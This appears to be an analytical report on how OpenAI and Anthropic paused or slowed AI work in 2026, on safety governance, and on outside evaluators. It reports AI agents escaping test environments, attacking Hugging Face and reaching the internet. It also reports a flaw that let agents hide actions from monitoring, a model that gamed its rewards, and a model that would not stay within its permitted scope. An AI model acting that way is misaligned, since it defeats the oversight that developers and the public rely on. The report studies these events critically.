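OpenAI published this account on 20 July. According to its later technical report, it found the same day that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face a week earlier. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped, because it had underestimated the model's abilities, as Pachocki explained in Constantin (2026), *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The company had learnt to watch one unusually persistent model closely, but had not done the same in every test.

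Anthropic had a similar gap. It spent the spring hardening its security but later admitted that this work had not covered evaluations, especially those run by outside organisations. All three incidents it reported on 30 July happened in an outside organisation's test environment.

After the attack, OpenAI first stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It restored a restricted form of code execution fairly quickly, then decided separately whether each of the other workloads could resume. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks to secure its training environments. It held its largest run for longer, until 28 August, because it wanted more evidence of alignment as well as better security. Some smaller experimental runs were still paused on 1 September.

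The August requirements didn't prevent another incident. On 20 September, 23 days after OpenAI restarted the large run, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again stopped work on its most capable models.

That pause ended on 1 October, but OpenAI didn't announce this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quoted the company as saying that reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models had resumed. Some confusion remained at the end of November, when Infocom, a Greek outlet, reported that TechCrunch had asked OpenAI whether the pause was continuing.

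Fixing the configuration error would not have taken 11 days, but OpenAI also used the pause to have teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the live internet, and OpenAI repaired these before it resumed. Although this account comes from OpenAI, it is good evidence that the pause achieved something. The environments that OpenAI had judged safe enough to restart training in August therefore probably contained some of the same flaws.

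Two outside AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, also found weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year. One flaw could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions out of OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers hadn't verified the fixes.

Anthropic's pauses were narrower. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company stopped outside organisations' hacking tests of its unreleased models and briefly stopped its own. It built a system that blocks a model's attempts to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person. It also asked outside testers to adopt practices such as checking before each test that the environment has no internet access. Gizmodo reported that Anthropic hadn't specified when the external tests would restart, but Anthropic's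 post says they have already resumed.

Anthropic also paused higher-risk training environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards. It told Axios that the pause gave it time to install live monitoring and strengthen the barriers around its models (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). Most reinforcement learning had resumed by 31 August, but some environments were still awaiting review.

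### Stopping before an incident

Anthropic had stopped some work earlier in the year because its own checks found problems. In February it discarded three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview, which had learnt to game its rewards. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month because it was producing them faster than it could check them. It also found that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which both it and OpenAI try to avoid. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems and put them back only after fixing them.

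These two decisions are weak evidence of how Anthropic ranks capability and safety, because a model that cheats at its tasks is also a worse product.

Moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy was a bigger sacrifice. Some researchers also left pretraining and reinforcement learning to work on safeguards, and product teams paused most new features. These moves began in early April, as Fortune (2026) noted, months before the July incidents, although some coverage in September described them alongside Anthropic's response to those incidents. Most teams had met their conditions for returning by early summer.

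The security team had concluded that Anthropic's exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences, partly because Mythos was now capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. Anthropic was also keeping Mythos from general release at the time. It didn't cite a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy as the reason for moving the engineers, so managers seem to have decided to move them because they saw a risk growing.

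Anthropic's delay to pretraining was a similar judgement. In an explanation reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei said the company had "recently decided" that its next generation of models needed better alignment and security than it then had. It therefore moved the start of pretraining from November to January, mainly to guard the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and improve its alignment. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company also moved more than 100 employees to safety projects, on top of the dozens it had already moved.

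Amodei wrote that the delay was "not due to any safety or security incidents", or to a credible concern that one had occurred. Nothing public contradicts him. But in August Anthropic had written that the July incidents made better security even more urgent than it had believed. Those incidents could have helped raise the standard even if no new incident caused the delay.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra (Otago Daily Times, *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns*, 2026) is harder to classify. The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI had planned to release the model publicly in October, but that in internal tests it didn't reliably stay within what it was permitted to do. Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had praised GPT-6 Astra for staying within its authorised scope. The decision followed a threshold rule if OpenAI set a pass mark before testing GPT-6.1,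 but it was a judgement if executives saw the results and then decided they were too poor. An outsider can't tell which without knowing when OpenAI chose the pass mark.

### Did a rule decide, or did executives?

Altman cited a loose rule for the August pause. He wrote that OpenAI had always said it would act "if we felt that model capabilities were outstripping the pace of safety and alignment", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. But this promise depends on what executives feel, so it would have been equally consistent with a pause in June or no pause at all.

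The Preparedness Framework doesn't explain the two-week pause or the hold on the largest run very well either. OpenAI said in August that it needed an approach that went beyond the framework, which it was already rewriting. It also worked out the requirements for restarting the large run while that run was on hold. At that stage, a company knows how much each extra requirement will delay the work, and fixing rules in advance is supposed to avoid that.

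Anthropic's executives seem to have been more cautious than their written policy required. On 14 August the company argued that its most capable models wouldn't need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. By then it had probably paused some of its training environments, which is a much smaller step than stopping a model. But if the formal assessment didn't require a pause, somebody must have stopped those environments for another reason.

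Anthropic describes pacing inside a company as decisions that "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". Taken literally, this means no gain in speed can justify any loss of safety. In practice, Anthropic stopped the work that worried it most and continued the rest, which is closer to a trade-off.

### What OpenAI's new monitoring costs

OpenAI introduced one rule that could settle conflicts before they reach executives. If its monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system alerts the safety, security and research teams. They have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alert is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. According to OpenAI, staff have to carry out the pause themselves, although Fortune described it as automatic.

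The rule puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. In June, OpenAI's responders let the suspicious evaluation continue. If the same evaluation set off a highest-priority alert now, they would have to show that it was harmless before letting it continue.

Monitoring uses a lot of computing power. Detectors check the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) and pass anything worrying to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI requires this system for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Since 7 August it has also required the system whenever anyone runs Astra with tools.

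OpenAI estimates that its safety monitoring uses compute equal to "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored", where inference means running a model to produce output rather than training it. Constantin described this estimate more broadly, as "a fifth of the machine". OpenAI says it won't bill customers for the monitoring compute, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

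To see why the wording matters, suppose a reinforcement learning run uses 100 units of computing power, 60 for the model's attempts at tasks and 40 for updating it. Monitoring the attempts adds 20% of 60, or 12 units, so the run uses 12% more. If such runs make up a third of the company's computing and it monitors nothing else, its total computing use rises by 4%. OpenAI says the extra computing needed varies substantially between workloads, and nobody outside the company has checked its estimate.

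Even 4% would be a lot of money for a company of OpenAI's size. Unlike the cost of a two-week pause, this cost continues for as long as the monitoring does.

### How much did the companies give up?

Neither company stopped work completely. OpenAI kept smaller training runs going in August and released Astra in September. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, also in September, and two more models in November, shortly before its shares began trading.

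A partial pause can still be substantive. If the danger comes from models that can use tools and reach the internet, stopping other work adds little. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, argued that pacing means giving a company enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard, however long that takes. By that test, the August pause looks too short, because OpenAI found many more weaknesses after the incident in September.

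Pressure from staff may also have mattered. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, considered OpenAI's August effort legitimate but argued even more of its researchers would have left without a pause. Several senior safety staff had already left, including Heidecke, its head of safety systems. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, saying neither company was acting responsibly. Losing researchers also reduces a company's capability, so an executive could pause work to keep them without putting safety first.

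Anthropic's commercial timing has attracted the most suspicion. Its shares began trading on 19 November, and Amodei announced the pretraining delay 11 days later. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the sceptical blog Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. Anthropic had already disclosed in its October prospectus, among the risks to investors, that it was delaying pretraining by more than a month. After the listing, it could present the same delay as leadership on safety.

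This criticism is fair about the publicity, but it also supports Anthropic's claim that the delay was real. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so even this critic believes that Anthropic delayed something. Anthropic disclosed the delay before the listing, when it was more likely to deter investors. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the day of the announcement, but index funds had to buy them that day, so the rise doesn't show whether investors thought the delay was costly.

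The companies say stopping or delaying work put them at a real competitive disadvantage. OpenAI described "great cost and delays to frontier research". Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up about half of a three-month lead if all of it carried through to the launch, but Anthropic might recover some of that time if better security prevents later interruptions.

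Decisions to hold back models that were ready, or nearly ready, to sell are better evidence of sacrifice. OpenAI gave up an October launch when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, though it could still sell GPT-6 Astra. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June and probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Four months without general sales of its best model is a much larger sacrifice than a six-week delay to a model it hasn't begun to train.

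OpenAI also says it had to make such choices without knowing whether other companies were meeting comparable standards. It made this complaint on 30 November, when Altman and Greg Brockman, its president, proposed limits that all companies would share (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). When OpenAI announced its pause on 18 August, for example, Anthropic was publicly saying that it didn't need one. Anthropic disclosed 13 days later that it had stopped some of its own training.

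## Should one executive hold both mandates?

In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, a vice president of research who also headed alignment, and made her vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems since 2024, left the company. Saachi Jain took over as interim head and reported to Glaese, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026), which summarised a Wired report.

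Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the company was training models much faster and releasing them more often, and so had "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". He said in a statement that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches.

Critics replied that a safety team inside research is less independent and has less leverage to delay a product, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. Chen took the faster schedule as given and rearranged safety work to fit it. A safety chief outside research might have asked for a slower one.

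OpenAI's earlier safety teams hadn't lasted long, however. The company dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024, its AGI Readiness team that October and its Mission Alignment team in February 2026. A separate safety team isn't very independent if it can be closed by executives whose plans it might block.

### What happened to the preparedness team?

OpenAI's preparedness team assessed whether models could cause catastrophic harm and designed ways to contain them. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. The company described the change as streamlining before a stock-market listing, according to *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026).

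OpenAI denied this on 18 August. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said, adding that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

The two accounts differ less than they seem to, because both describe senior staff taking charge of separate subjects. They disagree over whether those staff still form a team. The change may also have been gradual. An OpenAI spokesperson had already said in April 2025 that several teams shared the preparedness work, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*.

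It matters more whether someone assesses the subjects together. A model that is somewhat better at hacking and somewhat better at improving itself could be more dangerous than two separate assessments would suggest. OpenAI says this is Jain's job. The August statement called her "our head of safety" without the word "interim", so her appointment may be permanent. If the July reporting line still holds, she answers to an executive with both mandates.

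### Anthropic's version

Anthropic gave both mandates to a senior executive. In October 2024 it made Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, its Responsible Scaling Officer as well. His predecessor, Sam McCandlish, was also a co-founder with a senior technical job, so both men came to the post from model development.

Kaplan probably still has both mandates, judging by Expansión's November 2026 profile of the founders. But the profile doesn't prove that he still has the officer's title, which Anthropic could have given to someone else.

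Combining the mandates carries different risks at the two companies. At OpenAI, the chief executive accepts the residual risk after hearing from the Safety Advisory Group, so combining the mandates at a lower level mainly affects what safety staff find and how hard they press it. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer is one of two approvers. If Kaplan still holds the post, both approvers hold both mandates, and the second approval adds expertise but little independence.

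### Early influence or an independent approver?

The best argument for combining the mandates is that researchers make most of the important choices long before launch. An executive in charge of research can change those choices while that is still easy, and hears about odd results before anyone writes them up. Before OpenAI released its sycophantic update in 2025, for example, one person in charge of both research and launch testing would have had a better chance of noticing that no launch test measured sycophancy.

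Combining the mandates also makes it harder for an executive to blame someone else. If research and safety have separate heads, each can say after an accident that the other should have caught the problem.

The main argument for separating the two mandates is that people judge their own work poorly, especially when they have promised to deliver it by a set date. Another argument comes from the multitask model described earlier, in which a strong incentive to ship draws effort away from work that is harder to measure.

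Separating the mandates also makes disagreement visible. When the heads of research and safety disagree about a launch, one of them has to take the dispute to the chief executive or the board. An executive who holds both mandates can resolve the same conflict alone, and the board may never learn about it.

These arguments are mostly about different stages of the work, so a company doesn't have to choose between them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model starts with ten serious faults. A safety team inside research would fix six of them during development, while a separate team, which hears about them later, would fix four. At the launch gate, an independent approver would catch half of the remaining faults, and an approver who also runs research would catch a quarter.

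| Arrangement | Fixed during development | Caught at the launch gate | Released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety team inside research, research head approves | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Separate safety team, its head approves | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Safety team inside research, independent approver | 6 | 2 | 2 |

The first two arrangements are equal, and the third is better than both if an approver outside research can learn enough to catch half of the remaining faults. That assumption is optimistic, because the people best placed to explain the faults work for the executive who wants to launch.

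### What NASA's second shuttle accident showed

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had struck its left wing during launch 16 days earlier. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported that August, blamed NASA's organisation as well as the foam.

NASA had set itself a deadline of 19 February 2004 to launch a section of the International Space Station, and managers had a screensaver counting down to it. The board found that this schedule influenced how managers treated the foam. Foam had also struck a shuttle in October 2002, but managers didn't class that strike as an in-flight anomaly, a classification that would have obliged them to resolve the problem before the next flight.

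During Columbia's last mission, engineers tried three times to get pictures of the damaged wing from cameras outside NASA, but managers didn't pursue the requests. The manager who chaired the team in charge of the flight was also due to help manage the next launch. Accepting that the foam strike was dangerous would have meant delaying that launch. She was responsible for both safety and schedule, so she had a good reason to hope the strike was harmless. That probably made it easier for her to believe the engineers who thought the foam couldn't do much harm, though it doesn't show that she knowingly put the schedule first.

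The board recommended that an independent technical authority set the shuttle's technical requirements and have sole power to waive them. The authority would also decide what counted as an anomaly and verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost.

This goes much further than giving safety its own department. NASA had created a headquarters safety office after Challenger, but the board found that the office had no direct authority over the shuttle programme's safety staff, who relied on the programme for funding. Safety representatives attended the meetings about Columbia's foam and mostly kept quiet.

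The board also admired the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, which makes its engineers responsible for safety instead of leaving it to a separate department. But the programme's director serves for eight years and doesn't command the ships that use the reactors, so he can refuse a reactor without missing a deadline of his own to get a ship to sea. This is close to the third arrangement in the table.

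The Columbia board studied a single accident and judged the warnings in hindsight. Its findings are good evidence of how a shared interest in the schedule can stop a warning from being passed on, but they don't establish how many accidents an independent authority would prevent. NASA's engineers also had decades of flight data and written requirements that someone could waive, whereas an equivalent authority for AI would have to write many of the requirements first.

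### What happened to banks with strong risk officers

Banks provide larger samples. Many have a chief risk officer, who is supposed to restrain traders and lenders roughly as a head of safety might restrain a research lab. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli studied just over 70 of the largest listed American bank holding companies, using data from 1995 to 2010.

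One study scored banks on how strong and independent their risk management was. The index covered whether the bank had a chief risk officer, whether that officer was a senior executive, how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, and how experienced and active the board's risk committee was. The study measured danger mainly by tail risk, based on how far the bank's shares fell on the worst 5% of trading days in a year.

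Banks that scored higher before the financial crisis had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans and better returns during it. Over the whole period, a higher score in one year was associated with lower tail risk and higher return on assets the next year. The size of the effect in bank shares doesn't obviously translate into the risk of releasing an AI model, so the direction of the effect is more useful here than its size.

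The study can't rule out that cautious banks simply hire powerful risk officers. Comparing each bank with itself over time removes the effect of fixed differences, such as a long-standing conservative culture, but not the effect of changes, such as a new chief executive who promotes the risk officer and also sells the riskiest assets. The index also combines status with independence. A well-paid risk officer who reports to the chief executive could score highly, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of separate reporting.

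Fewer studies examine the reporting line itself. In a 2012 study, Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid found that banks whose risk officer reported to the board did better in the financial crisis, measured by share returns and return on equity, than banks whose officer reported to the chief executive. This is also a correlation, and it concerns losses to shareholders, whom a board has strong reason to protect. A board may care less about harm that falls mostly on people outside the company.

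The evidence from NASA and the banks is far from conclusive, but it points the same way. A research head can reasonably manage safety work during development, as Glaese does. The person who accepts the residual risk should not also be responsible for the launch date, and should have the rank, money and information to refuse. Neither company fully meets this test, though OpenAI comes closer on paper because its Safety and Security Committee can halt a release.

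### What dissent can achieve without a veto

Most people who object to a launch can't stop it. In June 2006, NASA's chief safety officer, Bryan O'Connor, and its chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, both recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery until engineers had redesigned part of the foam. Michael Griffin, the head of the agency, overruled them, and Discovery flew safely on 4 July.

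O'Connor and Scolese's objection still affected how NASA made the decision. It went on the record, the press reported it, and Griffin had to explain publicly why he accepted the risk. The two men still thought the danger to the shuttle was too high, but they chose not to appeal because the crew could have sheltered on the space station if the shuttle had been damaged. The flight was safe, but the outcome of a single flight doesn't show whether Griffin's decision was sound.

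That kind of dissent works only if the objector can raise it safely and somebody with power hears it. Both conditions came into doubt at OpenAI in October 2026, when the company dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. On 8 October, the week after, they published a letter to OpenAI's board members, its Safety and Security Committee, its Safety Advisory Group and its Mission Advisory Council.

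The letter asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside auditors, to preserve people's ability to monitor advanced models, and to let its safety researchers talk openly with outsiders, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. It also called for a pause in developing models that would be harder to monitor, according to Reporter.gr, citing CNBC.

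#### Why OpenAI dismissed them

The letter came after the dismissals, so it can't have caused them. The dispute is over whether OpenAI fired the three because of concerns they had raised earlier. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He wrote that OpenAI told him verbally it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He believed the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing its ability to monitor what its agents think, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni said he understood OpenAI to be implying he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denied.

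OpenAI replied on 9 October that the three researchers had violated clear policies on sensitive information, and that it had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what their letter described. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reported that the company said the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI didn't describe the further breach, and Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) noted that it gave no more specific reasons.

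Some evidence supports each side. Thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes Korbak as having recently posted that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy that he was allowed to say so, which suggests that OpenAI had tolerated his open criticism for at least a while. But all three fired researchers had been central to the company's work with outside safety groups, and a rule about sensitive information is easy to apply selectively to people whose job is to share it. Without the details of the alleged breach, an outsider can't tell which account is right.

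A separate safety department might not have protected the dismissed staff. Korbak says he learnt of his dismissal in a meeting with OpenAI's head of safety. Protection would have to come from outside management, for example from a board committee that reviews dismissals of safety staff before they take effect.

#### What the letter changed

OpenAI answered the letter within a day. It repeated its commitment to outside assessors and agreed that the whole industry, itself included, needed to commit to preserving monitorability, but it did not agree to a pause. It also said it was already finalising contracts with assessors, so the letter probably made an existing plan harder to abandon.

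The three could get this response partly because they no longer had jobs at OpenAI to lose. Their former colleagues could reasonably conclude that speaking up would put their own jobs at risk. At NASA, O'Connor and Scolese lost their argument but kept their posts, which made it easier for the next official to object.

### Outsiders inside the building

Outside assessors have no launch date to meet and no career at the company to protect. On 12 September 2026 Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI. On 16 November the company announced its first agreements and said they also supported its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary safety agreement it had signed in September.

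Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) had explained why this kind of access is needed. Outside testers often saw only a finished model shortly before its release, and testing at that stage could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, which cannot be learned by testing the model alone.

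The four assessors have quite different jobs.

| Assessor | What it examines | What it may see | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems | Agreed claims, models and periods only |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model saved during training, transcripts and monitoring records | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
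| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | A handful of models, their raw reasoning, selected tests and safety documents | No published results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Internal models and systems, on terms the company calls "deep access" | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo Research is sending six people for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce has six weeks. Both have much longer than METR and Redwood had to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported that three researchers had six days on site and so much material that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents whose judgement they didn't fully trust.

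#### Whom they may speak to

Apollo's staff can discuss confidential matters only with employees OpenAI approved. Apollo can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. If any other employee approaches them, Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed able to speak to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

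These limits matter for the choice between capability and safety because a training record can show that a model misbehaved, but is much less likely to show that a manager refused a request for another week of testing. An assessor would learn about the refusal from an employee or an internal message. An employee who saw OpenAI dismiss three colleagues after contact with outside groups may not volunteer that information through a process the company supervises.

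OpenAI may have adopted the approval rules in good faith. It has trade secrets to protect, and a person who can read everything is a security risk. Its spokesperson, Gaby Raila, told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments, that the company expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to talk to employees who aren't on the approved list. But the same reasons applied in September, when Altman promised employee-like access.

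#### What they may publish

The assessors have more control over their conclusions than earlier testers did. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce has editorial control of its report, although OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information. Transluce takes no payment for the pilot. It will publish which access requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

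Apollo has similar terms. OpenAI can't ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, according to extracts that thezvi collected. But Apollo can't publish something it learnt from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can publish that it declined. Readers may therefore know that an assessor is missing something important but not what it is.

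Thezvi thinks the programme is worth having but doesn't meet Altman's pledge, and Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Thezvi's most important criticism is that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. An assessor could conclude that the company's tests are excellent without finding out whether executives heeded the results. Balesni said that in his last week at OpenAI he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access. He said he asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public promise, and nobody had a good answer.

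The dispute became public in early December. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the scope of the whole assessment as "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reported Chen's reply that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access. Chen said the assessors had access to the company's largest training run so far, its transcripts and monitors, and staff, and could ask for more. Neither man publicly identified a specific request that OpenAI had refused.

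Both descriptions could be accurate, since one very large reinforcement learning run is still only one part of one model's training. Studying that run could be enough to find deception in it, but couldn't rule out deception in other runs or in internal use, which Apollo also set out to examine. Nightingale's researchers expect Apollo to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

Chen's part in the dispute shows that the dual mandate also extends to outside scrutiny, because the executive responsible for research was defending the limits on an external check of that research. But Transluce can take disagreements over access directly to the Safety and Security Committee, which will also receive its full, unredacted findings. The committee would then have evidence that hadn't come through research executives.

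The first Transluce report will be about the quality of the tests, so the committee may learn little from it about whether anyone acted on the results. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow it in early 2027 with an assessment of about eight weeks that would include information on how test results affect release decisions.

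## Do explicit priority procedures change decisions?

Priority procedures sometimes change decisions, most clearly when they require particular people to stop work or take a specific precaution. General statements that safety comes first have been less effective. Nobody appears to have run a controlled study of such procedures at an AI company, so much of the evidence comes from a computer simulation, French factories, Microsoft and operating theatres.

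### Does it help to have fewer goals?

One simple policy is to pursue every goal at once and reject any change that makes one of them worse. Ethiraj and Levinthal (2009), in *Hoping for A to Z While Rewarding Only A*, simulated a company that worked this way. It had four departments, 24 yes-or-no decisions and up to eight goals, and every decision affected every goal by a random amount. In each of 250 rounds, the company tried reversing one decision and kept the change only if no goal suffered. The researchers ran each version of the simulation 250 times and measured average performance across all the goals on a scale from 0 to 1. Performance started at about 0.5.

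Performance rose to about 0.66 with one goal but only to 0.58 with two. With eight goals it didn't improve, because almost every possible change hurt at least one of them.

When the decisions don't affect one another, some simple arithmetic reproduces these results. Reversing a decision has an even chance of helping each goal, so with $G$ goals the chance of helping them all is $1/2^G$. A change that helps a goal improves that decision's contribution by a third on average, which is the average gap between two random numbers from 0 to 1. The company should therefore finish at about

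$$0.5 + \frac{1}{3 \cdot 2^G}$$

This gives 0.67 for one goal, 0.58 for two and 0.50 for eight. Each extra goal halves the improvement.

Ethiraj and Levinthal then tried three alternatives in a company whose decisions did affect one another: giving everyone the same single goal, giving each department its own goals, and having everyone work on one goal at a time and change it periodically. All three did better than pursuing four or eight goals at once, and dividing the goals between departments worked best when there were eight. When the company took goals in turn, performance dropped sharply at each change.

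These results are weaker support for ranking capability and safety than they may seem. With only two unrelated goals, the formula gives an average of 0.58 whether the company pursues both or ignores one, because ignoring one goal shifts all the improvement to the other. When the goals conflicted, Ethiraj and Levinthal found that concentrating on one hurt the rest, and that alternating between goals worked better.

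They also assumed that managers can't weigh goals against each other on a single scale, and acknowledged that the problem would be trivial if managers could. They cite a good deal of psychological research showing that people find this hard. But an executive who can make even a rough trade-off between risk and launch value should get stuck less often than the simulated company did.

#### Evidence from French factories

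Real companies show a similar pattern. *What do multiple objectives really mean for performance?* (Obloj and Sengul, 2020) compared the objectives that French manufacturers set with the results they achieved. For most objectives, firms did better on a measure when they made it an explicit objective, but this benefit shrank as they added others. Boston College, Sengul's employer at the time, reported that firms lost about half the gain from setting a goal because they were also pursuing others.

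Firms that set objectives for both market share and costs managed the trade-off between them much better than firms that set an objective for only one or neither. An AI company might therefore benefit from setting explicit safety targets even if it never ranks safety against capability.

The study is a limited guide to AI companies. Its examples are commercial goals such as costs, revenue and margins, which are much easier to measure than safety. Firms also chose their own objectives, so a well-run firm might set clearer objectives and perform better for other reasons. Its main result is about how many goals a firm has, so it can't show what happens when a firm ranks them.

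How a company organises its work seems to matter too. Sengul writes in *When Firms Pursue Multiple Goals, Organization Design Is Crucial* that frequent face-to-face coordination and performance-based pay reduced the downside of having several goals, while coordinating through information technology increased it. The finding on pay probably doesn't apply to AI safety, given Holmstrom and Milgrom's warning about rewarding people when an important part of the work is hard to measure.

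### Microsoft's instruction to choose security

Microsoft has twice told its staff which goal comes first. On 15 January 2002 its chairman, Bill Gates, sent every employee a memo on "trustworthy computing". He wrote that if they had to choose between adding features and fixing security problems, "we need to choose security". Taken literally, this gives security absolute priority over features. The Register, a technology news site, published the memo in full and suspected it was "another PR smokescreen".

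Within weeks, Microsoft suspended work on the next server version of Windows for a month so that developers could train in security and review the existing code, according to *Security Coding Halt, New Hires*, an outside analyst's report (Cherry, 2002). *Microsoft Shelled Out Millions on Security* (Fisher, 2002) reported that the review lasted nearly two months. In March, Microsoft delayed the release of the new server software, according to an eWeek timeline.

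Gates said that more than 8,500 engineers put their work on hold and that the halt cost over $100 million, according to InternetNews' *Microsoft Spent $100M on Trustworthy Computing*. The number of engineers is plausible, because Redmond Magazine's *Gates Urges Trustworthy Computing in Memo* (2002) had relayed a New York Times report before the halt that Microsoft would train 7,000 programmers. Two months' work by 8,500 people is about 1,400 years of engineering. The money was a smaller sacrifice, at roughly 0.4% of Microsoft's revenue that year.

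The halt clearly changed what thousands of people did, but the memo's general ranking may not have caused much of that change. Microsoft had already hosted a conference on secure software in November 2001 and published a guide to writing secure code in December. The halt was also a direct order to specific teams to suspend all new features, so their engineers didn't have to decide whether security mattered more than a particular feature.

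The memo's wording may have mattered more in everyday arguments. In BetaNews' *10 years after Bill Gates' Trustworthy Computing memo* (2012), a former member of Microsoft's security response team recalled that the memo gave security staff leverage in disputes. He had handled the company's security communications for years, so he isn't neutral, but he was well placed to notice a change.

#### Did Windows become more secure?

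Microsoft reported that Windows 2000 Server needed 40 security bulletins rated "critical" or "important" in its first 320 days on sale, while Windows Server 2003 needed nine in the same period. eWeek's *Microsoft Claims Security Win with New Development Rules* reported another company comparison, in which bulletins fell from 62 for Windows 2000 to 24 after the new rules. Michael Howard, who helped create the rules, called the results encouraging but avoided firm conclusions.

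His caution was sensible, because Microsoft rated the seriousness of its own bulletins and there was no comparison group of similar products without the new rules. The company also shipped Server 2003 with more features turned off, which left attackers less to attack and would explain part of the fall. But turning features off was also a choice of security over convenience.

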